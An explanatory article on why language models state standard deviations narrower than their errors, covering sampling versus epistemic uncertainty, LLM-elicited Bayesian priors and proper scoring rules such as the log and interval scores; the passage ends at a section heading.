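# Why language models state too little uncertainty: narrow standard deviations, and sampling variability mistaken for lack of knowledge

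## What happens when a language model is asked for a standard deviation

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. Analysts have begun to ask these models numerical questions, such as how strongly two measurements are correlated, how much a risk factor raises the odds of a disease, or how warm a city is in December. An estimate is hard to use without some idea of how wrong it may be, so analysts often ask for its uncertainty too. The uncertainty that a model writes in its answer, as a number, an interval or words, is called verbalised uncertainty. One form is a stated standard deviation, a single number for how widely the plausible values of the true answer spread. Models often state a standard deviation far smaller than their actual errors.

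### One request and its answer

In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate the correlation between two columns of a real table, repeating this for 2,096 pairs of columns. They gave the model the column names and a description of the table, but no rows of data. Along with the correlation, they asked for "the standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty", which they told the model could not be zero. Each reply consisted of these two numbers.

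A language model might reply 0.5 and 0.1 when asked about a table of weather stations with columns for altitude and precipitation. The 0.5 is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 (every point lies on a falling line) to 1 (every point lies on a rising line), with 0 meaning no linear tendency. At 0.5, higher stations tend to be wetter, with many exceptions.

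The 0.1 has meaning only together with a probability distribution, which divides a total probability of 1 among the values the correlation might have. The mean is the average of those values, each weighted by its probability. The standard deviation measures how far the values lie from the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, calculated with the same weights. If half the probability is on 0.4 and half on 0.6, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1.

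Many distributions share that mean and that standard deviation. By convention the reader of such an answer assumes the bell-shaped normal distribution, which puts about 68% of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within 1.96. The reply therefore amounts to a claim that the true correlation lies between 0.30 and 0.70 with 95% probability. That is a strong claim about a table that the model has not seen. Had the second number been 0.3, the same arithmetic would give a range from −0.09 to 1.09, which runs past the largest possible correlation and rules out little except a clearly negative one. (GPT-4o wrote 0.1 for about three quarters of the pairs.)

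Statisticians call a distribution of this sort a prior, because it describes an unknown quantity before anyone has looked at the data. An elicited prior comes from questioning an expert, which is slow when the expert is human. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) describes the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which a facilitator teaches the experts some probability and then leads a group discussion. In one variant, the experts build a histogram by placing chips in bins. Prompting a language model takes only a few seconds, but there is no facilitator who could explain which kind of uncertainty the standard deviation is meant to describe.

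### Three places to read a spread

A language model writes a number in pieces. It works with tokens, which are short strings such as a word, a digit or a decimal point. At each step it assigns a score ℓ to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The answer "−0.69" might take four steps: a minus sign, a zero, a point, and then "69", where "60" and "70" were also possible. The probability of the full answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked at each step. If the minus sign had probability 0.8, the zero and the point were nearly certain, and "69" had probability 0.25, then "−0.69" had a probability of about 0.2.

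After the correlation, the model writes a standard deviation, which an analyst can read as a spread. The model generates this number token by token too, and the digits need not come from a calculation, because they appear as a probable continuation of the text.

A standard deviation can also be calculated from the token probabilities, by listing the numbers that the model could have written in place of its estimate, working out the probability of each, and applying the definition of the standard deviation to the list. Gong and Castro Fernandez did this for the correlation, using a prompt that didn't ask for a standard deviation. A statistical test rejected a normal distribution for 2,095 of the 2,096 pairs. The test was severe, since it treated the probabilities as if they were 1,000 observations and the model tends to write round values. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that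 a mean and a standard deviation can summarise the token probabilities.

An analyst can measure the scatter of a model's answers without access to its probabilities, by asking the same question many times and computing the standard deviation of the replies. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, had models continue a series of numbers and took 100 draws per question. They point out that this takes a lot of computation, because each number spans several tokens and each token requires another run of the model.

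These three spreads can differ. The written figure has no mechanical link to the other two. Repeated answers come from the token probabilities, and the distribution of many answers will match those probabilities if the model answers immediately and the software uses the probabilities unaltered. But most software has a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax. When the temperature is near zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so a hundred replies to one question will normally be identical and have zero spread, however large the model's error is.

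Reasoning also breaks the link. Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that this reasoning may determine the value before the answer begins. The token probabilities for the answer then concentrate on that value, even if another run would reach a different one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that token probabilities may be less reliable for reasoning models.

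Gu and colleagues also tested whether a model's behaviour matches its description of a spread. They asked models to draw one number from a named distribution, such as the digits 0 to 9 with equal chances or a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, repeating the request in independent calls. The models' reasoning showed a good understanding of the distribution, but their answers did not follow it. For the normal distribution, the samples from Gemini 3.0 Pro failed a test of fit with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴², meaning that true draws would almost never fit so badly. With reasoning switched off, the smaller model Qwen3-8B gave a single digit a probability of 66% when it should have been 10%. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes the same gap for coin flips and dice. These experiments supplied the distribution in the prompt, so they cannot show whether a model's own estimate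 of its uncertainty is right.

Despite the missing link, the network does carry information about the spread of its own answers. Piskorz and colleagues trained small auxiliary networks on the internal activations of Llama-2-7B, an older open model. Before the model had produced any digits, these networks could predict how widely its 100 sampled answers would scatter. That scatter may be much narrower than the model's errors, though.

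### What people do with the answer

Standard deviations from language models are mainly used in priors for analysing small datasets. Bayesian statistics combines a prior with the data to give a posterior distribution. When there are only twenty patients or house sales, a good prior can supply information the data lack. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, had models write a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for every coefficient in a regression. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025) uses priors from a language model to study glioblastoma, a brain cancer.

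The narrower a prior is, the more it influences the result. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model turned a description of a confident belief about a proportion into a Beta(5, 5) distribution, centred on 0.5. Selby and colleagues use a rule of thumb that a Beta(α, β) prior counts as much as α + β observations, so this one counts as much as ten. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the most probable value was 0.667, which is between the prior's 0.5 and the data's 0.8, as it should be. But Selby and colleagues also found that Mistral 7B, a small open model, occasionally gave values of α of 1,000 or more, and ten tosses would barely change a prior that strong.

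Gong and Castro Fernandez used priors for a different purpose, to screen hypotheses. Software can now compute tens of thousands of correlations from a city's public records, most of them trivial, and a prior helps to sort them. If the prior for daily temperature and ice cream sales centres on 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.8 is unsurprising, but an observed −0.2 against a prior centred on 0.5 is worth investigating. They mixed 15 correlations that experts had flagged as interesting with 100 random ones from Chicago and ranked all 115 by how improbable they were under the prior. Eight of the top ten were the experts' choices, compared with the one or two expected from a random order. The prior in this test came from heavily smoothed token probabilities, not from the standard deviations that the model had written.

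Analysts also want estimates where data are missing. Selby and colleagues deleted entries from tables and had language models fill them in from the rest of the row. The models of the time, from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, mostly did worse than standard statistical methods. The prompts asked for a single value. An analyst who treats that value as a measurement leaves its error out of the rest of the analysis. This is a good reason to ask for a spread as well, provided the spread reflects how far off the value is likely to be.

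### What a narrow answer does

Return to the weather stations, and suppose the true correlation is 0.1. An analyst collects data, which happen to give exactly 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for their own error. The prior has its mean at 0.5. For two normal distributions, the combined estimate is a weighted average in which each source has a weight of one over its squared standard deviation. (Zou and Liu use the matrix form of the same rule.) The result depends heavily on the second number in the model's reply:

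| Prior standard deviation | Share of weight on the prior | Combined estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10% | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 80% | 0.42 | 0.33 to 0.51 |

Every row uses the same correct data. With the two tighter priors, however, the interval is narrower and misses the true value, so the analyst is more confident in a less accurate estimate.

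In screening, standard deviations that are too narrow cause false alarms. The estimates from Gong and Castro Fernandez's own method missed the observed correlation by 0.26 on average, so finding 0.2 where the model predicted 0.5 is an ordinary error. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a gap of at least 0.3 has a probability of about one in three. With 0.1, the probability drops to about one in 370, and the pair needlessly goes to the top of an expert's reading list.

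Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, found this problem in medical data. They asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT how six patient characteristics, such as age and blood pressure, are related to the risk of coronary artery disease. Each model proposed a tighter and a looser set of priors, and assigned 60 or 65% of its confidence to the tighter set. The researchers then scored the priors by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimate that the data alone support, which is larger when a prior gives little probability to the values the data favour. Claude's tighter set averaged 2.15 and its looser set 1.07, while Gemini's averaged 4.04 and 1.55. Gemini's tight prior for the effect of sex scored worst, at 18.00. It correctly put men at higher risk, but its estimate of the effect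 was too small and its spread too narrow to allow for a larger one.

A wider standard deviation can also make a prior worse. ChatGPT's looser priors were centered on zero for every effect and were so vague that they scored worse than its tight ones, 4.19 against 2.38. These scores compare the priors with an estimate from one dataset, which a sound prior may reasonably contradict.

A narrow prior does most harm when its centre is wrong. Zou and Liu built a test in which the true coefficients were random numbers, so the centres supplied by Claude Opus 4.7 were bound to be wrong. With 20 observations and the model's own standard deviations, predictions were 0.095 worse than with a plain prior centred on zero, measured in log-loss, which penalises giving low probability to what happened. Setting the prior's width from the data instead reduced this gap to 0.023. On three benchmarks where the centres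 were good, the models' own standard deviations gave slightly better predictions than the data-driven width, by 0.5 to 2.5%. The problem is that the analyst has to rely on the stated standard deviation to judge whether the centre is good.

### A spread is not a percentage of confidence

Much of the research on verbalised uncertainty concerns confidence percentages rather than standard deviations. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this confidence as the model's own assessment of how likely its answer is to be correct. A model might say with 95% confidence that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Such percentages are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

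Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked five models for percentages of this kind. Most of the answers were between 80 and 100%, typically in multiples of 5. On school arithmetic problems, the models' accuracy was much lower than their stated confidence.

Later work has not removed the problem. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, measured calibration errors of up to 44% in five commercial models. Whether token probabilities are more reliable than stated confidence seems to depend on the setting. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that found stated confidence less reliable, while *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites work showing that stated confidence could be better calibrated in models trained with human feedback, particularly on multiple-choice questions.

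Findings about a model's confidence in factual answers don't carry over directly to standard deviations. "Canberra" is right or wrong, but an estimated correlation of 0.5 is almost never exactly right, so 90% confidence in it has no definite meaning until someone specifies how large an error is acceptable. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, a standard deviation gives the probability for any margin of error. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability that the truth lies within 0.05 of the estimate is 38%, within 0.1 it is 68%, and within 0.2 it is 95%.

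## Three things a stated spread can describe

A reader needs to know what a standard deviation describes before turning it into probabilities. When someone asks how uncertain an estimate is, the standard deviation given in reply could describe how much individual cases differ, how much one sample differs from the next, or how little the person answering knows about the true value. For the same subject, these can differ by a factor of ten.

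### Adult heights

Suppose the adults of a country average 170 cm, and the standard deviation of their heights, s, is 10 cm. Here s describes how much people's heights vary. If heights roughly follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of adults are between 160 and 180 cm tall. A bigger survey gives a more accurate estimate of s but doesn't tend to make it smaller, because measuring more people doesn't change how much their heights vary.

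Now suppose a survey team picks n adults at random and averages their heights. A second team would pick other people and get a slightly different average. To see how different, take the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The variances of independent measurements add up, so the summed height of n people has variance n·s². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The square root of that is the standard deviation of the average, which statisticians call the standard error:

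standard error = s/√n

It measures sampling variability, which is how much a statistic changes between random samples from the same population. Here it is 1 cm for samples of 100 adults and 0.1 cm for samples of 10,000.

A person who has seen no data reports a different kind of spread. Guessing the average height in a country they know little about, they might say 168 cm and expect to be wrong by about 4 cm. These 4 cm describe missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, rather than variation within the country, because the true average is one fixed number. Neither s nor n determines this spread. It shrinks if the person learns which continent the country is on, and two people who know different things can state different spreads without either being mistaken. But someone who has seen no data and answers "1 cm" is claiming to know the average about as well as someone who has surveyed 100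 people.

### The same spreads for a correlation

The correlation between altitude and annual rainfall is a property of a collection of weather stations, and individual stations scatter around the line that relates the two. Here ρ (rho) is the correlation across all the stations in a region, and r is the correlation in a sample of them. If the relation is linear and the scatter is even, the standard deviation of rainfall among stations at the same altitude is √(1−ρ²) times the standard deviation among all stations. For ρ = 0.5 the factor is 0.87, so knowing a station's altitude reduces the standard deviation of a rainfall forecast by only 13%.

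Sampling variability is the difference between r in one sample and r in the next. For normally distributed data, its standard deviation is approximately

SD(r) ≈ (1 − ρ²)/√(n − 1)

When ρ is zero the formula is exact, for a geometric reason. If we subtract each column's average from its entries, we can treat the n numbers left in each column as the coordinates of an arrow. These numbers sum to zero, so each arrow lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. If the columns are unrelated, the second arrow points in a random direction relative to the first. If we scale the second arrow to length 1, the squares of its n − 1 perpendicular components add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/(n − 1). The component along the first arrow is r, and r averages zero, so the variance of r is 1/(n − 1).

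With 100 rows, the standard deviation of the sample correlation is 1/√99, or about 0.1, when the true correlation is zero. Gong and Castro Fernandez derive this value in their analysis of GPT-4o, whose most common answer by far was 0.1. Strong correlations vary less from sample to sample, because when points lie close to a line, almost any sample of them lies close to the same line. With the same 100 rows, the standard deviation is 0.05 at ρ = 0.7 and 0.02 at ρ = 0.9. The formula also requires the number of rows, n, which GPT-4o's prompt did not include.

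Gong and Castro Fernandez also use altitude and rainfall to illustrate epistemic uncertainty. They suggest that the correlation might be 0.7 in the United States and 0.6 in Germany, so a model that isn't given the country can't determine the true correlation. Both values are true correlations, so this uncertainty doesn't come from sampling. Learning the country would resolve it, but adding a million rows would not help someone who can't see the data.

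Their example shows the kind of doubt but understates its usual size. If the two countries are equally likely, the mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is only 0.05. But the country could be one of two hundred, the table could record daily or annual rainfall, and the model may be wrong about the places it seems to know. If the true correlation is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.3. This is a realistic size for GPT-4o. Gong and Castro Fernandez's own method had an average absolute error of 0.26, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.33 if the errors are normal and centred on zero.

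### Adding the two parts

Anyone who predicts the correlation in an unseen table doesn't know ρ, and even if they did, the table's r would differ from it. The law of total variance gives the combined spread from both sources.

Let M be the average of r over everything the person considers possible, and let m(ρ) be the average of r when the true correlation is ρ. The distance from r to M has two steps:

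r − M = [r − m(ρ)] + [m(ρ) − M]

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each step plus twice their product. For any fixed ρ the second step is a constant, while the first averages zero by the definition of m(ρ), so the product averages zero too. That leaves

Var(r) = E[Var(r | ρ)] + Var(E[r | ρ])

where E stands for an average and the vertical bar for "given". The first term is the sampling variance, averaged over the possible values of ρ. The second is very nearly the variance of the true correlations themselves, because the correlation in a sample averages almost exactly ρ.

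With a sampling standard deviation of 0.1 and a spread of 0.3 between the possible true correlations, the total is

√(0.01 + 0.09) = √0.10 ≈ 0.32

Without the sampling part, the stated spread would fall only from 0.32 to 0.30, but leaving out the ignorance would cut it to 0.1, about a third of its proper size. A 95% interval calculated from 0.1 extends 0.196 on either side of the estimate. If the actual errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.32, that interval contains the observed correlation only 46% of the time.

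A larger sample shrinks only the sampling part. In a table of 10,000 stations, the sampling standard deviation is at most about 0.01, and the total is still √(0.0001 + 0.09) = 0.30. For a person who hasn't seen the table, the total stays at 0.3 or above however long the table is. Learning the country removes much of the 0.3 but leaves the sampling part.

The person's uncertainty about ρ shrinks once they can compute r from the rows, because r is evidence about ρ. When two normal distributions are combined, the reciprocals of their variances add. Here those are 100 from the data and 11 from the earlier belief, so the standard deviation for ρ falls from 0.3 to 0.095, and sampling variability now accounts for nearly all of the remaining uncertainty. Researchers reporting on their own data can therefore use a standard error to say how wrong their estimate may be, at least if the sample was random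 and the measurements sound. A model that has been given none of the rows is not justified in using a standard error this way.

### Chance and ignorance

The two terms of the formula roughly correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation, which remains even for someone who knows the process that produces the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but could look up the answer to the second question in a dictionary.

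One event can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), who argue that most people have intuitions about both, use the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as an example. Uncertainty about whether he was there came mainly from a lack of knowledge, while the success of the raid depended mainly on chance.

A single probability hides the difference, as coins of unknown bias show. Imagine three coins:

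- a coin that the person knows to be fair
- a coin whose chance of heads, α, could with equal probability be anything from 0 to 1
- a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, each equally likely

For every one of them the next toss has a probability of one half of landing heads. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the first two to show that averaging over the possible biases erases the distinction. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and the variance of one toss is 1/4 for each coin. The law of total variance divides this quarter into the average of α(1 − α), which is chance, and the variance of α, which is ignorance:

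| Coin | Chance part | Ignorance part | SD of one toss | SD of the share of heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Unknown bias | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Two heads or two tails | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Over 100 tosses of the fair coin, lucky and unlucky results largely cancel. The unknown bias does not cancel, because it affects every toss in the same direction. Earlier tosses also help predict the next one only for the coin of unknown bias. After eight heads in ten tosses, the probability of another head has risen to 0.75 for that coin but is still 0.5 for the fair coin.

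Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on engineering risk, treat this dependence as an important reason to distinguish the kinds of uncertainty. Events that would otherwise be independent become linked when the same ignorance affects them all, and an engineer who overlooks the link can misjudge how likely several parts are to fail together. Similarly, if an analyst requests twenty correlations from one unnamed country, a wrong guess about the country can skew all twenty estimates at once, and averaging them won't remove much of the error.

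### Sampling error under both labels

Sampling error is harder to classify than a coin toss because, under these definitions, the same formula can measure either chance variation or ignorance. Suppose an analyst knows that ρ is zero and wants to predict r in the next sample of 100 stations. The standard deviation is 0.1, and only seeing the sample would reduce it, so this is chance variation. Now suppose the analyst doesn't know ρ and estimates it from one sample of 100 stations. The standard error is again about 0.1 if the correlation is weak, but it now measures ignorance of ρ, and collecting data from 10,000 stations would reduce it to 0.01.

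The literature is split on whether the standard error is aleatoric or epistemic. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review of how physicists and machine learning researchers use the two terms, finds that most authors associate aleatoric uncertainty with repeating the same experiment many times. That would make the standard error aleatoric. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a confidence interval for the bias of a coin as an example of measuring epistemic uncertainty, and the width of that interval comes from a standard error.

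*Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2019), a blog post, quotes a survey saying that aleatory uncertainty generally concerns future events. The tables in Gong and Castro Fernandez's test already existed, with their rows already drawn, and each had one fixed correlation. For the model, then, even the sampling part of the 0.32 is lack of knowledge about a settled fact. Gong and Castro Fernandez call the 0.1 aleatoric because they are describing how r would vary around a fixed ρ if someone drew the sample again. That is a reasonable description of the number, but it depends on an imagined repetition that nobody will carry out.

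### Do the labels depend on the model?

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen accept this kind of ambiguity. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if that person doesn't. Two analyses of the same world can therefore label the same uncertainty differently.

Suppose half the adults in a country are men averaging 177 cm and half are women averaging 163 cm, and the standard deviation of all their heights is 10 cm. That spread looks irreducible to an analyst who records only the country. Recording sex as well reduces it to √(100 − 49), or about 7 cm, and adding the parents' heights would reduce it further. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about aleatoric uncertainty in general, which one can reduce in practice by measuring additional features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that a model with more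 features needs more data to fit, so uncertainty from lack of knowledge increases as the apparent randomness decreases.

With chatbots, the boundary can move during a conversation because a chatbot can ask a follow-up question, as Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*. While it can still ask "Which country?", its uncertainty about the correlation is reducible, but if it has to answer immediately, the uncertainty is irreducible given the prompt. Researchers have given missing context opposite labels. Gong and Castro Fernandez call the unnamed country a case of epistemic uncertainty, while *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) counts the ambiguity of a question as aleatoric. Its method writes several clarifications of the question, appends each in turn, and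 measures how much the model's answers change between them. Applied to the weather stations, with "in the United States" and "in Germany" as the clarifications, the method would count the gap between 0.7 and 0.6 as aleatoric uncertainty.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that machine learning researchers should replace the distinction because its two words cover too many quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, a model's current estimate of noise, and the uncertainty a model would retain after unlimited data. These are the same only in special cases. "Epistemic" has a similar problem, as the trick coin shows. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner with just two theories left, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is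 impossible. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining theories, but close to its minimum if it means the number of theories not yet ruled out.

Attempts to measure the two parts separately have also gone badly. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study by Mucsányi and others of twelve methods that split a prediction's uncertainty into these parts. The estimates of the two parts had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so a case that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Poor estimation may explain some of this, but the parts are also related in principle. Noisier data leave an analyst less sure of the mean, because its standard error, s/√n, is proportional to s for a given sample size.

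Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision in which someone chooses a number a in place of an unknown z and incurs a penalty that depends on how far off it is. If the penalty is (a − z)², the best choice is the mean of that person's beliefs about z, and the expected penalty is the variance of those beliefs. The standard deviation is thus the natural measure of uncertainty when the penalty is squared error, and another penalty would lead to another measure. How much of the uncertainty is reducible then depends on z and on the data that could be collected. In the weather station example, suppose data could be collected from unlimited further stations in the same country. If z is the correlation in the next sample of 100, the new data would remove the 0.09 and leave the 0.01, whereas if z is ρ, they would remove all the uncertainty.

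The same framework separates how uncertain a model is from how accurate it is. The expected penalty is calculated from the model's own beliefs, so it can be small even when those beliefs are inaccurate and the actual penalty is large. Only a comparison with outside data can show whether this is happening.

### Why the distinction is still useful

People questioned the distinction before it was used in machine learning. In a review of earthquake risk methods, the US National Academies asked whether analysts needed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since the division depended on which models they chose. An arbitrary choice of model can therefore change a decision based on the division.

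That objection matters less when the purpose is to state a total. The unnamed country contributes 0.09 to the variance of r whether it counts as chance or ignorance, and the total is still 0.32. The harm comes from leaving a part out, and the two words serve as a checklist against that. A person who has stated a sampling error can then ask what they don't know about the true value and how they could find out.

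Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend the labels on similar practical grounds, because within a given model they show which uncertainties an analyst could reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues criticize the words but would also keep them, provided that authors say exactly what they mean by them. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) also ask for explicit assumptions in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, using wind on a building as their example. Gusts occur by chance, but engineers infer their strength and frequency from past records, so the description of that chance partly reflects ignorance. The 10 cm spread for heights has the same weakness if it comes from a small survey.

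### Spread of what, given what

The labels are open to argument, but a standard deviation's meaning is usually clear once you know what quantity it describes and what information it takes as given. In the height example, changing either one changes the standard deviation. The table assumes that s is 10 cm throughout and that the person's initial uncertainty about the national average has a standard deviation of 4 cm.

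| Spread of | Before any measurements | After measuring 100 adults | Knowing the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The height of one more adult | 10.8 cm | 10.0 cm | 10 cm |
| The average of a new sample of 100 | 4.1 cm | 1.4 cm | 1 cm |
| The true average | 4 cm | 1.0 cm | 0 cm |

Every entry is a correct standard deviation for some question about height, but a person who reports 1 cm before taking any measurements has used the wrong column.

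Gong and Castro Fernandez asked GPT-4o for "your confidence in the predicted correlation" as a standard deviation. "Your confidence" suggests the model's own ignorance, but they didn't specify whether they meant the correlation in the table or in the population behind it, or what the model should take as given. For the weather stations, the right standard deviation would be 0.1 for r in a sample of 100 if ρ is known to be zero. If the model has only the column names and the description, it would be 0.3 for ρ and 0.32 for r in a table of 100 rows. Gong and Castro Fernandez scored each answer against the correlation computed from the table's rows, so they needed the 0.32.

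## How to measure whether a stated spread is too narrow

One answer can rarely show that a stated standard deviation is too small. If a model estimates a table's correlation as 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true correlation is 0.1, the estimate is off by four standard deviations, but even a forecaster who states the right spread will sometimes miss badly. An evaluator needs many questions with known answers and a rule for scoring the replies. The choice of rule matters because a model can satisfy some rules by being vague, while others reward overconfidence.

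### Coverage and sharpness

The simplest check is to turn each reply into a 95% interval, as for the weather stations, and count how many intervals contain the true value. The share that do is called coverage. Each interval is supposed to contain the true value with 95% probability, which is called the nominal level, and coverage well below that level is a sign of overconfidence. The check needs a fair number of questions. Even with 100, a forecaster whose 95% intervals are correct will usually have coverage anywhere between 91% and 99%.

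A forecaster who knows nothing can easily get good coverage. For correlations, an interval from −1 to 1 has 100% coverage but is useless. A uniform density, which spreads the probability evenly over that range, has a central 95% interval from −0.95 to 0.95. Gong and Castro Fernandez found that this interval contained 92.3% of the correlations in their test, although it ignores what the columns are. A forecaster could even reach exactly 95% coverage by giving the whole range nineteen times out of twenty and an impossible value otherwise.

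Coverage does not measure sharpness, which is how narrow a forecast's intervals are, regardless of whether they are right. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) recommend choosing the sharpest forecasts among those whose probabilities match how often things happen. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who knew the current conditions with one who gave the same long-run distribution every time. The two forecasters' 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, but the second forecaster's intervals were 41% wider.

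### Information content

A single score can take both coverage and sharpness into account. Information content is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the value that occurred:

information content = −log p(observed value)

Lower scores are better. Gong and Castro Fernandez adapted the measure from Claude Shannon's information theory, and statisticians call it the logarithmic score. The forecasting site Metaculus uses it to evaluate its users' forecasts, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The score is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2, and one bit equals 0.69 nats. Each halving of the density adds one bit. The uniform density on −1 to 1 is ½ everywhere, so it scores 1 bit whatever the true correlation is. This is a convenient baseline because it is the score of someone who knows only the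 range.

A density is a probability per unit of the quantity, so it can be greater than 1, and then its information content is negative. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of 3.99 at its centre, so an outcome exactly at the centre scores −1.38 nats. The score also depends on the units. If an evaluator records correlations as percentages, every density falls by a factor of 100 and every score rises by ln 100, or 4.61 nats. The difference between two forecasters' average scores stays the same, provided they answered the same questions. Average scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare even in the same units, because one set may be easier.

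Scoring forecasters by the logarithm of the density they gave the observed value, rather than by the density itself, removes an incentive to state too narrow a spread. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The density itself isn't a proper score, because someone who believes in a bell curve can expect a higher score by putting all the probability near its peak. They also cite a theorem by José Bernardo that, under mild conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score that depends only on the density at the observed value.

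### The best standard deviation for a normal forecast

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the information content of an observed value x is

−ln p(x) = ln(σ√(2π)) + (x − μ)²/(2σ²)

If the forecaster states the same σ every time, averaging over many questions replaces the squared error by its mean:

average = ln(σ√(2π)) + (mean squared error)/(2σ²)

The first term increases with σ and penalizes vague forecasts, while the second decreases with σ and penalizes errors. The derivative of their sum with respect to σ is 1/σ − (mean squared error)/σ³, which is zero when σ² equals the mean squared error. The best σ is therefore the root-mean-square error, so a forecaster gains nothing by stating a larger or smaller one.

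Suppose a model's estimates of correlations have a root-mean-square error of 0.33. If we ignore the limits at −1 and 1, the average negative log density under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is ln(σ√(2π)) + 0.33²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.1, this is −1.38 + 5.44 = 4.06 nats. The average is lowest at σ = 0.33, where it is 0.31, and it is 0.34 at σ = 0.4. A uniform density from −1 to 1 gives 0.69.

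By this score, the same estimates are better than no forecast if their standard deviation is 0.33, but worse than no forecast if it is 0.1. The break-even point is about 0.2. Averaged on the logarithmic scale, the forecast with 0.1 gives the true value 1/29 of the density that the uniform distribution gives it.

The log score penalizes a standard deviation that is too small more than one that is too large by the same factor. Stating one three times too large scores 0.65 nats worse than the best value, while stating one three times too small scores 2.90 nats worse. A forecaster who is unsure how wide a spread to state should therefore lean towards the wider one.

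### The interval score

Some forecasters give only an interval, with no density to take the logarithm of. For an interval from l to u with a nominal level of 1 − α, the interval score adds the width to a penalty for missing:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from x to the interval)

The distance is zero if the interval contains x. Lower scores are better. Statisticians also call this score the Winkler score, after a 1972 paper by Robert Winkler. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, applied it to intervals written by language models.

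At the 95% level, α is 0.05, so each unit by which the interval misses the true value is penalized as much as 40 units of width. If the true correlation is 0.6, an interval from 0.30 to 0.70 scores its width, 0.40. If the true correlation is 0.1, the same interval misses by 0.20 and scores 0.40 + 40 × 0.20 = 8.40. An interval from −0.09 to 1.09 scores 1.18 in both cases.

The factor 2/α makes the score proper. For a 95% interval the factor is 40, so raising the upper end by a small amount d always adds d to the score and subtracts 40d whenever the true value lies above the interval. This lowers, and so improves, the expected score as long as the true value has more than a 1-in-40 chance of lying above the upper end. The best upper end therefore leaves exactly 2.5% of the probability above it, and the best lower end leaves 2.5% below it. The score rewards intervals that are narrow and put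 the right probability in each tail. Unlike coverage, it also penalizes a miss more the farther the true value lies from the interval.

### The continuous ranked probability score

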